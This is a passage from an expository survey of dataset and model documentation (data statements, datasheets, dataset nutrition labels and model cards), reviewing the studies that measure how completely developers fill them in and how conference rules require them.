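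When such facts are missing, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend estimating them from surveys of a larger population, such as Wikipedia editors when the missing fact is gender. They advise against using software to guess a person's gender from their name. A survey is more respectful, but it describes the average user of a site, and curators seldom collect a random sample. People who comment on videos about a religious dispute may differ a good deal from other YouTube users. A survey of Twitter users would have been almost useless for the hate-speech collection, which a few accounts dominate. In such cases it seems better to write "not known", which the guide allows.

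Even when the creators do have this information, the guide's privacy advice limits what others can do with it. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend giving demographic details for the dataset as a whole and not attaching them to individuals. A reader can then learn, for example, that a third of the speakers were over 60, but nobody outside the project can test whether a system works worse for those speakers, because the recordings aren't labelled by age.

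Researchers could simply ask annotators for their details, and recent figures show how often papers report them. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling and rating tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main language-technology venues. On a test set of 41 papers, the model matched the agreed human answers about as well as two people matched each other. The table shows the share of tasks for which papers gave each detail about the annotators.

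| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Proficiency in the language | 17.6% | 26.2% |

The percentages may be too low, because the model was instructed to count a detail such as age only if the paper gave actual numbers, so it would have ignored a phrase like "young adults". They may also be too high, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, and these probably describe it better than most. They don't think every paper needs every detail. An annotator's age, for example, matters little for marking verbs but may matter for judging whether a joke is offensive. Even among papers on subjective topics such as hate speech and humour, fewer than 35% reported whether the annotators were native speakers.

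Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce a good example of reporting from 2023, by Haber and colleagues, who had 14 people label 15,000 comments for online attacks. It gives the annotators' nationalities, languages, ages and genders, and the ethnicity of each person who was willing to state it. All of this fits into a paragraph, so lack of space is a poor reason for leaving it out.

Bender and Friedman did not have to deal with text written by software in 2018. For a dataset of such text, McMillan-Major and Bender want the demographics, if available, of the people whose language was used to train the software. This information will almost never be available for a commercial language model, because the developer would have to know and publish who wrote a large part of the web. Kunilovskaya and colleagues more practically suggest that researchers who use a language model for labelling report the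 exact model and version, the instructions it received and how they checked its work. Others could then repeat the labelling, though they would still not know whose judgements the model had learned to imitate.

### Writing by hand or by machine

Some workshop participants wanted software to help write data statements. McMillan-Major and colleagues left those comments out of their analysis of the workshop but responded to them. They argue that a good data statement requires careful thought about the data, and that automation tends to distance the author from the dataset. They also expect a format designed for machines to be harder for people to read. They make an exception for standard language codes, which let software identify languages missing from a catalogue of datasets.

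Croissant, an open, machine-readable format for describing datasets, has different aims. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, structure and licence so that search tools can find the dataset and programs can load it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, values it for making data easier to find and letting software check the description. Dataset-hosting sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face generate the basic file automatically.

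The disagreement is smaller in practice, because the hosting sites fill in facts that software can read off the files, and nobody learns much by typing those out. The sites leave the format's "Responsible AI" fields, which cover matters such as bias and limitations, for the creators to complete. The weakness is in how these entries are checked. NeurIPS offers a validator that tests whether a file is complete and correctly formatted, but it can't check whether an entry about bias is true or whether its author ever looked at the data.

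Language models can now extract facts from ordinary prose, so a document no longer needs a rigid format for software to search it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues paid about €8,300 to do this for nearly 2,000 candidate papers, or roughly four euros each. But a language model can also write a plausible paragraph on limitations for someone who hasn't thought about them, so the case for people writing their own statements matters more than it did in 2020. That case still rests on the organisers' experience, as they did not compare statements that people wrote themselves with statements that software produced.

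### What conferences require in 2026

The 2018 paper includes a scenario set in 2026 in which the ACL, the main professional association for language technology, proposes making data statements compulsory, and papers from under-represented regions then decline. Bender and Friedman worried that a standard imposed too quickly would shut people out, so they called for research with a wider range of practitioners. The 2020 workshop was their response. Some of the later advice also makes statements easier to write for researchers with fewer resources. McMillan-Major and Bender tell writers not to give up on a statement just because information is missing, and they suggest a standard sentence for people whose institution offers no ethics review.

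The ACL has been more lenient in practice than in the scenario. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for its conferences, requires a section on limitations and a completed checklist on responsible research. Authors must state whether they documented their data, including the groups it represents, and whether they reported the basic demographics of their annotators. The guidance on these points recommends data statements, but ACL Rolling Review accepts "no" if the authors justify it. A paper may be rejected without review if its authors systematically leave questions unanswered or give misleading answers. Since 2025, the conferences have also published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, as announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

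The checklist does not seem to have made much difference to reporting on annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details its paper gave. The average rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, went up slightly when the checklist was introduced in 2022, and then grew more slowly than before. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. A sudden jump was also unlikely because the checklist accepts any reasonable excuse. Their data can't establish whether the checklist had an effect, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

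In 2021 and 2022, the NeurIPS datasets track recommended a datasheet, a data statement or a nutrition label. In 2024 it encouraged authors to supply a Croissant file, though NeurIPS admits that the tools were immature and that many found the process a burden. The file later became compulsory, and in May 2026 Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that it must now include a minimum set of Responsible AI fields. According to NeurIPS, leaving them out can be grounds for rejection. The rule covers only papers on this track that present a dataset.

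Unlike a data statement, the compulsory fields don't cover who the speakers were, though authors must name groups that the data over- or under-represent. NeurIPS requires more information about use than a data statement does. Authors must list the uses for which they have evidence that the data are valid, the uses for which they have none, and any that they advise against. The online form for these fields, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, also asks when they expect the dataset to fail. A hospital could compare such a list with its own plans more easily than it could interpret a table of demographics. But the list includes only uses that the creators thought of, and the university that gave away DiseaseAlert is unlikely to have thought of its use in Abuja.

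A large conference did make documentation compulsory in 2026, though both the conference and the document were different. Finding out whether researchers from under-represented regions now submit less would require comparing submissions by country before and after the change. Another new rule would complicate that comparison at the ACL. ACL Rolling Review has announced that from October 2026 it will guarantee a review only to papers with a qualified contributor, who vouches for the paper and takes on reviewing duties in return. A research group with no established members may find it harder to recruit such a person than to spend the two or three hours that Bender and Friedman allowed for writing a data statement.

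## Datasheets and the Dataset Nutrition Label

Data statements cover only language data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a document for datasets of any kind, including photographs and film ratings. They want datasheets to help people judge whether a dataset suits their task, and to make the dataset's creators think about what they are doing. They therefore say that creators should read all the datasheet's questions before collecting any data, and that software should not fill in the answers.

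The researchers revised the questions over about two years, partly by testing them with product teams at two large US technology companies. The product teams were more likely to answer ethical and legal questions when these came up at the relevant stage of the work than when they were in a separate section. On the advice of lawyers, the researchers also replaced questions about legal compliance with questions about the underlying facts. The final version, from 2021, has 50 questions in seven groups, covering a dataset from the decision to create it through to its maintenance.

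Because datasheets cover every kind of data, they have less room for detail about people. Creators report which groups a dataset identifies, such as age groups, and how large each one is. They also report who collected the data and how much they were paid. But no question is about the annotators' backgrounds, so a datasheet for the hate-speech tweets could have left those out. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding Bender and Friedman's questions when a dataset consists of language. Other researchers have written versions of the datasheet for particular fields, such as *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023). A datasheet would have been better than the data statement for the tweets in one respect, because creators must state whether the data show how items are related, for example which ratings came from the same user. That question might have prompted someone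 to mention that a few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets.

### The questions about use

In the group on uses, creators state

- which tasks people have already used the dataset for;
- where to find a list of papers or systems that use it;
- what other tasks it could serve;
- whether anything about its contents, collection or labelling could affect future uses, for instance by leading to unfair treatment of some groups, and what users could do about it;
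- which tasks it should not serve.

These questions are about tasks, and a task is only a small part of the application context. Transcribing speech is the same task in a recording studio and in a patient's kitchen, but the error rates can be very different. The question about future uses comes closest to covering the setting. A creator could answer it by noting that all the speakers wore headsets, so users should expect more errors with a distant microphone. Nothing in the datasheet covers the institution that uses a system, its staff or what they do with a result. Creators also usually answer these questions before releasing the dataset, when they know least about who will use it.

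*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), a study of 7,433 dataset descriptions on the hosting site Hugging Face, reports that only about 2% of them had a section on what to consider when using the data. In Hugging Face's own user study, people found the part about limitations the hardest to write.

### A datasheet for BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books, mostly fiction, that researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT downloaded from the ebook site Smashwords. OpenAI later used it to train GPT models, and Google used it to train BERT, a language model that by 2021 helped process almost every English query on Google's search engine. The paper that introduced BookCorpus described it in a short paragraph and six statistics.

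Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote the missing datasheet, although they had not helped create the dataset. Its creators no longer offered it to the public, but Bandy and Vincent found the files through a security hole in the creators' website, which they reported. The table summarizes each group of questions and its answers.

| Group | What creators report | Answer for BookCorpus |
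|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Purpose, creators, funders | To train software that matches films with books; funders include Google, Samsung and public agencies |
| Composition | Number and kind of items, errors, offensive or private content | 7,185 different books, many of them in several copies; some authors' email addresses |
| Collection | Method, dates, workers, consent, ethical review | Automatic download; dates unknown; no consent from authors |
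| Preprocessing | Cleaning and labelling, and whether the raw data survive | Some cleaning, with no record of the steps |
| Uses | Past, possible and unsuitable tasks | More than 30 language models; caution for any task |
| Distribution | Who can obtain the data, and on what terms | Formerly on the creators' website, with no stated licence |
| Maintenance | Hosting, corrections, updates | Nobody maintains the original; others have built replicas |

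The creators had reported 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent compared the files and found only 7,185 different books, of which 2,930 appeared more than once, six of them five times. Just over a third of the files were therefore surplus copies. Whether the duplicates matter depends on how the collection is used. They may have done little harm when the creators matched films with books, but developers of language models often try to remove repeated text.

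The files still contained the notices from the front and back of the books, and these revealed the copyright problems. A sentence forbidding redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appears 111 times. Bandy and Vincent also looked up 2,680 of the books on Smashwords and found that 406 were no longer free. They conclude that the distribution of BookCorpus violated the copyright restrictions of many books, but leave the details to copyright experts. One author said of the collection, "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

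Romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus, compared with 16.0% of the books listed on Smashwords in April 2021. The comparison is rough, because the first figure includes duplicates and the site's categories seem to have changed. For example, BookCorpus has 600 books under "Vampires", and the 2021 list has none. Bandy and Vincent worry that a language model could learn explicit content and gender stereotypes from these novels and repeat them to people who never chose to read such a book. That would be emergent bias, but Bandy and Vincent did not test any model for it.

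Bandy and Vincent did more than fill in a form to reach these findings. They added the question about genre themselves, and they found the duplicates only by comparing files. Gebru and colleagues stress that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. For example, if BookCorpus's creators had written a datasheet in 2015, they would probably have repeated their figure of 11,038 books.

The answers about use are the least specific. Bandy and Vincent write that BookCorpus could contribute to almost any English-language task. They recommend that users select a part of it that suits their purpose, but leave the question of unsuitable tasks to later research. It is hard to see how they could have been more specific. By 2021, people were using language models for tasks as different as web search and training volunteer counsellors. Someone documenting a collection of romance and fantasy novels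 can't say much about whether a model trained on them and many other texts is suitable for training counsellors.

### Whether engineers notice more with a datasheet

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. The study was part of a dissertation and became a journal article in 2021. Boyd recruited 23 people who were working with or studying machine learning and had an average of 3.5 years of experience. They had about 25 minutes to plan a project for a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour.

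Participants received 171 photographs of faces as possible training data. Boyd deliberately chose an unbalanced set, in which about 71% of the pictures showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet. It mentioned that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. Boyd recorded the participants' screens while they thought aloud, then interviewed them with increasingly direct questions.

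Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first problem. One participant, who had been joking that much of the document was irrelevant, grew uneasy on reading that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it. Four participants, all with a datasheet, suggested replacing the photographs altogether.

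The result is encouraging but weak. If datasheets made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The datasheet also stated two of the problems almost outright, so the experiment partly tested whether people would read it. Ten of the 11 did, although three initially complained about its length and closed it. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about racial bias. The abstract says that datasheets also helped people notice problems earlier, but Boyd did not report times because the moment of noticing was too hard to determine.

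When Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal problems, every participant could name at least one, except for one who had a datasheet but never opened it. Most of these engineers evidently knew what could go wrong with face recognition and only needed a reason to mention it. A colleague who asks about such problems at a meeting might therefore achieve as much as a datasheet, and Boyd suggests something similar. The study doesn't show whether a datasheet helps with problems its reader has never heard of.

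The experiment is also informative about application context, although Boyd didn't design it to be. All the participants had a description of the planned use, so unlike the hospital in the DiseaseAlert story, they could compare the data with the setting. They widely agreed that the photographs differed from what the shops' cameras would record, but they disagreed about whom the training data should represent. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, others the US population, and others equal numbers from each group. The datasheet had some information about the people in the photographs, but only the jewellery chain could have told the participants who visits its shops.

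Three other studies bear on how people read such information, but none repeats Boyd's comparison. *EUCA* (2021) showed members of the public a card about an AI system's training data, and some took a larger dataset as a reason to trust the system. For *BenchmarkCards* (2024), ten practitioners looked at standard descriptions of the tests that developers use to compare language models. Most said the cards would help them choose and understand such tests, and some wanted to see sample questions. This is evidence that people like the documents, but it doesn't show that they make better choices with them.

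The third study is more worrying. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), crowdworkers saw a biased model's predictions with one of three amounts of explanation. The fullest version added charts and short profiles of similar candidates from the training data. As the title indicates, such additions can lead people to support a discriminatory model without good reason. The effect of the profiles alone is uncertain because they appeared with the charts, and neither is the same as a datasheet. Still, the mere existence of a datasheet somewhat reassured one of Boyd's most attentive participants, because it seemed to mean that somebody had already discussed the concerns.

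Long documents also put some readers off. Google's Data Cards are shorter and are meant for readers with different needs, including engineers and people who make product and policy decisions. They summarise a dataset's origin, use and fairness tests, and explain choices that a reader could not work out from the data alone. Google means them to complement longer documents such as datasheets.

### Warnings that depend on the use

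The Dataset Nutrition Label was also designed to be short, and was later redesigned so that what readers see depends on what they plan to do. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) introduced the first version, which summarised a dataset's "ingredients" in a set of modules. Drawing on what they learned from people who work with data, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* that a single fixed label can't be relevant to everyone, because one dataset may end up in many systems. People looking for data usually start with a particular question, and often lack the time or expertise to find the facts that matter for it.

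The second version is therefore an interactive web page. It has a brief overview and a longer section of facts, many of them answers to questions from datasheets. In a third section, the reader selects a use case and then a prediction, such as a diagnosis from a picture of a skin lesion, and the page displays the alerts for that combination.

The colour of an alert shows whether a problem has a known fix. The Data Nutrition Project's question-and-answer page, *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, gives missing data as an example of a red alert, because there is no known way to fix it. A licence restriction is yellow, because users can comply with it. Green marks information that requires no action. A hurried reader could easily misread this scheme, since a yellow alert may concern a more harmful problem than a red one.

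*Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a published label for SLICE-3D, a collection of more than 400,000 skin lesion images from seven dermatology centres around the world. More than 13,000 people entered a competition to build cancer detectors with the images. The label uses a newer design, in which green means safe, yellow means risky and grey means unknown, but its advice is still tied to particular uses of the dataset.

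| Proposed use of SLICE-3D | Advice | Relevant fact about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, meaning deciding which patients a doctor should see first, from ordinary photographs | Suitable | The images resemble smartphone photographs |
| Diagnosing rare kinds of lesion | Less suitable | Rare diagnoses such as Merkel cell carcinoma are absent |
| Examining people with darker skin | Less suitable | There is no record of skin tone |

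Li and colleagues compare this label with one for an older collection from 2020, which has over 30,000 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that dermatologists hold against the skin. They suggest that models trained on the older images may suit specialists who use this instrument, while SLICE-3D may be better for sorting pictures that patients send from their phones. This advice describes the application context in more detail than any of a datasheet's questions about use, because it covers the equipment, the user and the stage of the workflow.

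However, the same project can fall under both the suitable and the less suitable uses in the table. If a clinic in Abuja wanted to sort patients' phone pictures by urgency, the table would list that task as suitable but its use on most of the clinic's patients as less suitable. The clinic would have to notice both entries and decide that the second matters more. A reader who stopped at the first suitable use would miss this, and would also miss that a triage system cannot avoid rare diseases, because patients send in their pictures before anyone knows what they have.

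Good labels also take work. Li and colleagues answered about 60 questions, wrote to the dataset's curators and had two dermatologists with experience of AI review the draft. Without the dermatologists, a label's author might not know to warn users that the dataset lacks Merkel cell carcinoma. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective, and that how labels affect people's choice of dataset "remains underexplored".

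### Uses that nobody listed

Like the lists of uses that NeurIPS requires, datasheets and labels include only uses that their authors thought of. Gebru and colleagues concede in the final version of their paper that dataset creators cannot anticipate every possible use. Chmielinski and colleagues say much the same about the label, and add that some harms may become apparent only after a dataset has been in use, so later versions will have to deal with them. The Data Nutrition Project says its lists cover the most common known or intended uses and are "not meant to be exhaustive", and it advises anyone with a different use to consult experts in the subject.

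That advice is reasonable, but it helps least with emergent bias. A hospital that can't find its use on the label at least knows it has to look further, so it is in less danger than one whose use seems to be listed. A label for the language identifier in DiseaseAlert might well have listed "English posts on social media" as suitable. The hospital in Abuja would then have selected that entry and seen no warning about Nigerian English.

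Warnings about people and conditions are more robust than lists of approved tasks. The caution about darker skin applies to every use of SLICE-3D, including uses nobody has anticipated. A clinic can also see that the caution concerns its patients without any expertise in AI.

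## Model cards: stated intended use and results by group

A datasheet can suggest that a model will do badly on an unfamiliar dialect or darker skin, but only testing the finished model shows how badly. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish such tests on a one- or two-page card with every model they release. Their main demand was disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. They compared this with car safety, where female crash-test dummies came into use only after it emerged that women had a higher risk of serious head injury than men when another car hit theirs from the side.

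The original model card has nine sections. The name is now also used for much longer documents about general-purpose models, and in a US disclosure rule for clinical software.

| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type and licence |
| Intended use | Uses and users that the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
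| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of error, and the threshold at which the model decides |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least the share of each group |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
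| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to health or safety, steps taken to reduce harm |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data |

### Intended use, out-of-scope uses and factors

Under intended use, developers name the tasks they had in mind and can say where the model is meant to be used. For example, they might have built a plant recogniser for the whole world or only for the Pacific Northwest. They also name the intended users, such as hobbyists or businesses, which gives readers some idea of how robust the model is.

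Model cards have a separate entry for out-of-scope uses, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. Developers list technology that people might confuse with the model, and related settings where they might be tempted to try it. One example from Mitchell and colleagues is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). A similar line on a speech recogniser's card could have warned a home-nursing agency about very short utterances, which recognisers handled especially badly in recordings of nurses' visits. Like the nutrition label's caution about darker skin, such an exclusion also covers uses that the developer never thought of.

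The factors section of a model card covers the setting of use in the most detail. It includes groups of people, the instruments that capture the input, such as a particular camera or microphone, and the environment, such as poor light or humid air. Developers list the factors that could foreseeably affect the model, then those they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the card, because readers can quickly see which factors the developers did not test.

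Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations of factors, such as race and gender. To show why, they cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Separate error rates for women and for Black people can similarly hide a high error rate for Black women.

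The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Two genders and two age groups make four combinations. Adding the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, makes 24, and testing each in bright and dim light makes 48. Each combination needs enough test photographs for a reliable error rate, which is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals.

The card therefore covers much of the application context, namely the people, users, equipment and physical surroundings that a developer can foresee. It has no prompt about what somebody does with a prediction, or about the staff and rules of the institution that uses the model, although a developer can mention these under intended use.

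### Results for a smile detector

One of the two example cards describes a model that labels faces in photographs as smiling or not smiling. Its developers trained and tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The card suggests uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people and finding smiling photographs automatically, and describes the model as particularly intended for younger audiences. It rules out emotion detection because the annotators judged only how faces looked.

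The developers list eight factors that might matter: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. They tested only gender and age. They had no public collection of smiling faces labelled for the other six, so the card has no results for equipment or surroundings.

The card reports four kinds of error:

- the false positive rate, or the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling;
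- the false negative rate, or the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling;
- the false discovery rate, or the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong;
- the false omission rate, or the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

The first two measures are calculated over the faces and the last two over the model's answers. Which one matters most depends on the setting. In surveillance, for example, the people who run the system may care most about anyone it misses, while the people under surveillance care more about false alarms.

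At the threshold the developers chose, error rates range from 4% to 14%. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for any other group, so the model often labels them as smiling when they are not. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, meaning the model misses more of their smiles.

A single average could hide the problem with older men. Suppose that one in ten of the faces the model labels as smiling belongs to an older man, and that the label is wrong for 14% of these faces and 4% of the others. The example is invented, but its two error rates are the ends of the card's range. The average false discovery rate would be only 5%, even though the label would be wrong more than three times as often for older men as for everyone else.

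Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may not suit a diverse audience, and that it may be most useful where finding smiles matters more than detecting their absence, as in an app that picks out "fun moments". That advice is questionable, because such an app would leave out more smiling pictures of men than of women, and its choices would be least reliable for older men. The restriction to younger audiences doesn't help much either, because a teenager's photographs may include grandparents. The results by group are valuable, but somebody still has to work out what each kind of error would do in a particular product.

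The other example card is for Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is. This card does cover workflow, stating that the model should support human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments, but should not moderate automatically. The developers tested it on artificial sentences in which they swapped terms for different identities. The first version performed poorly on sentences with "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and the fifth did much better. The test shows little beyond the terms it included. It would not have revealed the higher score that Robyn Speer found for the name "Shaniqua", or a problem with African-American English.

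### What developers fill in

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, adopted the term early. It displays developers' descriptions of their models under the heading "Model Card" and offers a template and training materials, but doesn't check what developers write. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, examined whether the heading made a difference to the documentation. They checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the 2019 proposal. Fifty came from Hugging Face, 52 were cards that companies and GitHub users had chosen to write, and 30 were GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards.

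On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the recommended information as the GitHub descriptions that didn't mention model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Cards by companies and by GitHub users who had adopted the format were more complete, for example on out-of-scope uses, though these developers may have been more conscientious to begin with. Of the 132 documents, 32% described situations in which people should not use the model.

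Bhat and colleagues also found that answers were often vague. One card described a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" without saying whether it would work on news, reviews or social media. The card for Nvidia's PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces, was more specific. It warns of trouble with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects that are more than 20% hidden, and dark scenes. A shop owner could check whether the shop's own cameras produce such images.

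The heading probably had little effect because it comes after the work is finished. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that shows the card's sections next to the code as a developer writes it. In a lab study with 16 participants, data scientists who had the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) measured the gaps on a much larger scale. In October 2022, Hugging Face had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

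| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model. Far fewer reported how well it worked, and those who did tended to give one overall score for a whole test set, a practice model cards were supposed to end. Of the sections on uses, 58% explained what the model was for and only 8% mentioned misapplications. Model-building software automatically filled in about 85% of the sections on environmental impact. Software can estimate the emissions from training a model, but it has no comparable way to determine where people should not use the model.

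In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues read a random sample of 378 model cards from July 2022. About 52% had a heading for intended use, but more than half of those headings had nothing under them, perhaps because they came from a template.

When developers do describe out-of-scope uses, they often exclude whole classes of decision. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, studied 265 documents chosen because they discussed ethics, but even so, only about 27% included out-of-scope uses. Some of the exclusions are clear, such as a warning not to use a model that guesses personality from text for decisions about jobs or education. Others are circular. The card for the language model Falcon-180B excludes "production use without adequate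 assessment of risks and mitigation", but a hospital would consult the card to help it make that assessment. Gao and colleagues also found many statements about bias so general that they worked more like disclaimers.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

The earlier counts from Hugging Face date from when the site was much smaller. By February 2026 it hosted about 2.7 million public models, too many for anyone to read all their cards. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, therefore used software to extract information on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The software produces an inventory in a fixed format, and on average it filled in 19.5% of the fields that correspond to a model card. It found named datasets for 39% of the models. Nearly all the models had an entry for their primary purpose, but only four models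 had one for their domain.

These figures count only what the software could extract, so they probably understate what the cards contain. For example, a developer may describe the intended setting in a paragraph that doesn't match any field. Two smaller studies of the cards' text found more. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports out-of-scope uses in roughly 60 of 100 Hugging Face cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, searched 18 cards of popular models for keywords and found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Well-known models now often seem to come with some statement about use, but the same may not be true of other models.

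Model cards can still leave out most of what a deployer needs. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with what AI ethics specialists want them to contain. They derived 43 requirements from sources that included 26 ethics guidelines. They then examined ten cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The praised cards together covered 13 of the requirements, and the trending ones together covered 11.

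The shortfall is partly due to the form itself, since the 2019 proposal covers only 20 of the 43. Nearly all ten cards stated an intended use, but fewer discussed limitations, and Puhlfürß and colleagues found hardly anything on fairness or on the factors that affect accuracy. None explained how a person could overrule the model's predictions. Ten cards are too few for a precise estimate, but half of them came from a list of good examples, so a random sample would probably have larger gaps.

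### An experiment with downloads

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card affects how much people use a model. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card of about 600 words for each model, which took 40 minutes on average. They uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week. For each batch, they measured how weekly downloads changed between the three weeks before the upload and the three weeks after, and compared this with the change for 92 similar models whose cards they did not edit.

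| Batch | Change with new cards | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| First, 26 models | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second, 16 models | +29.0% | No significant change |

The result for the second batch is statistically significant, though its confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. The new cards made no visible difference in the first batch. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have held back downloads in that batch, but it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks after each upload, so it doesn't explain why the batches differ. With only 16 models in the second batch, a surge in interest in a few of them could have produced much of the increase.

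Even a clear increase in downloads would be weak evidence that people used the models better. Downloads include automatic requests from scripts and applications, which don't involve anyone reading a card. A detailed card usually explains how to run the model, and people may download the model for that reason alone. A useful card can also reduce downloads, for example when a hospital reads that a model works badly for its patients and chooses another. Measuring how often people reject an unsuitable model with and without a card would be more informative, but the experiment did not include this.

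More recent figures have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that the most downloaded tenth had cards with a median length of 451 words, about twice that of unpopular models. The researchers state that this does not show that longer cards make models more popular. Developers may put more work into the card of a model that many people already use.

### A declaration by the developer

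The main objection to the intended-use section is that it records only what a developer declares. Developers usually write it before most users have the model, so it contains no evidence of what those users do. People can also ignore the card or never open it. Developers also have an interest in listing many uses, because that attracts users, and many exclusions, because that may help to shift the blame if something goes wrong. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers see model cards merely as marketing.

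Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it, and they did not expect standards to become strict enough in the near term to prevent misleading cards. They saw the card as one tool among many, to be used alongside third-party audits, deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

A statement of intended use also gives outsiders a standard for judging developers and users. If a newspaper let Perspective API delete readers' comments without a moderator, anyone could cite the model card to show that the developer had advised against it. Readers can also check whether a developer tested a model on the people it is supposed to serve. Evidence about actual use would not be enough for either purpose, because it doesn't show what the developer said the model was for.

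This defence is convincing only if the declaration is specific, but the proposal lets developers define a use as broadly as they like. If they built a model simply to label images, they can write that, and almost any image labelling will count as intended use. A purpose as broad as "identifying the language of short texts" would only have reassured the hospital in the DiseaseAlert story. The hospital could have spotted the problem in results for each country's English, if the developer had thought to test the model on tweets from Nigeria.

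## Documents for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no fixed task or setting. A hospital may use it to summarise patients' records while a shop uses the same model to answer complaints. Data statements and model cards are hard to apply to such models because whoever writes them must be able to describe the people in the data and name the intended use.

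Bender and Friedman's hate-speech collection had only about 19,000 tweets. On the European Union's form for training data, the largest size category for text starts at 10 trillion tokens. Reading that much without a break would take one person more than 50,000 years. The sources are also more varied. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists public datasets, web pages, licensed archives, customers' conversations, material that companies pay people to write, and the output of other models. Nobody can individually describe everyone who wrote this text, and for the output of another model it isn't even clear who the speakers are.

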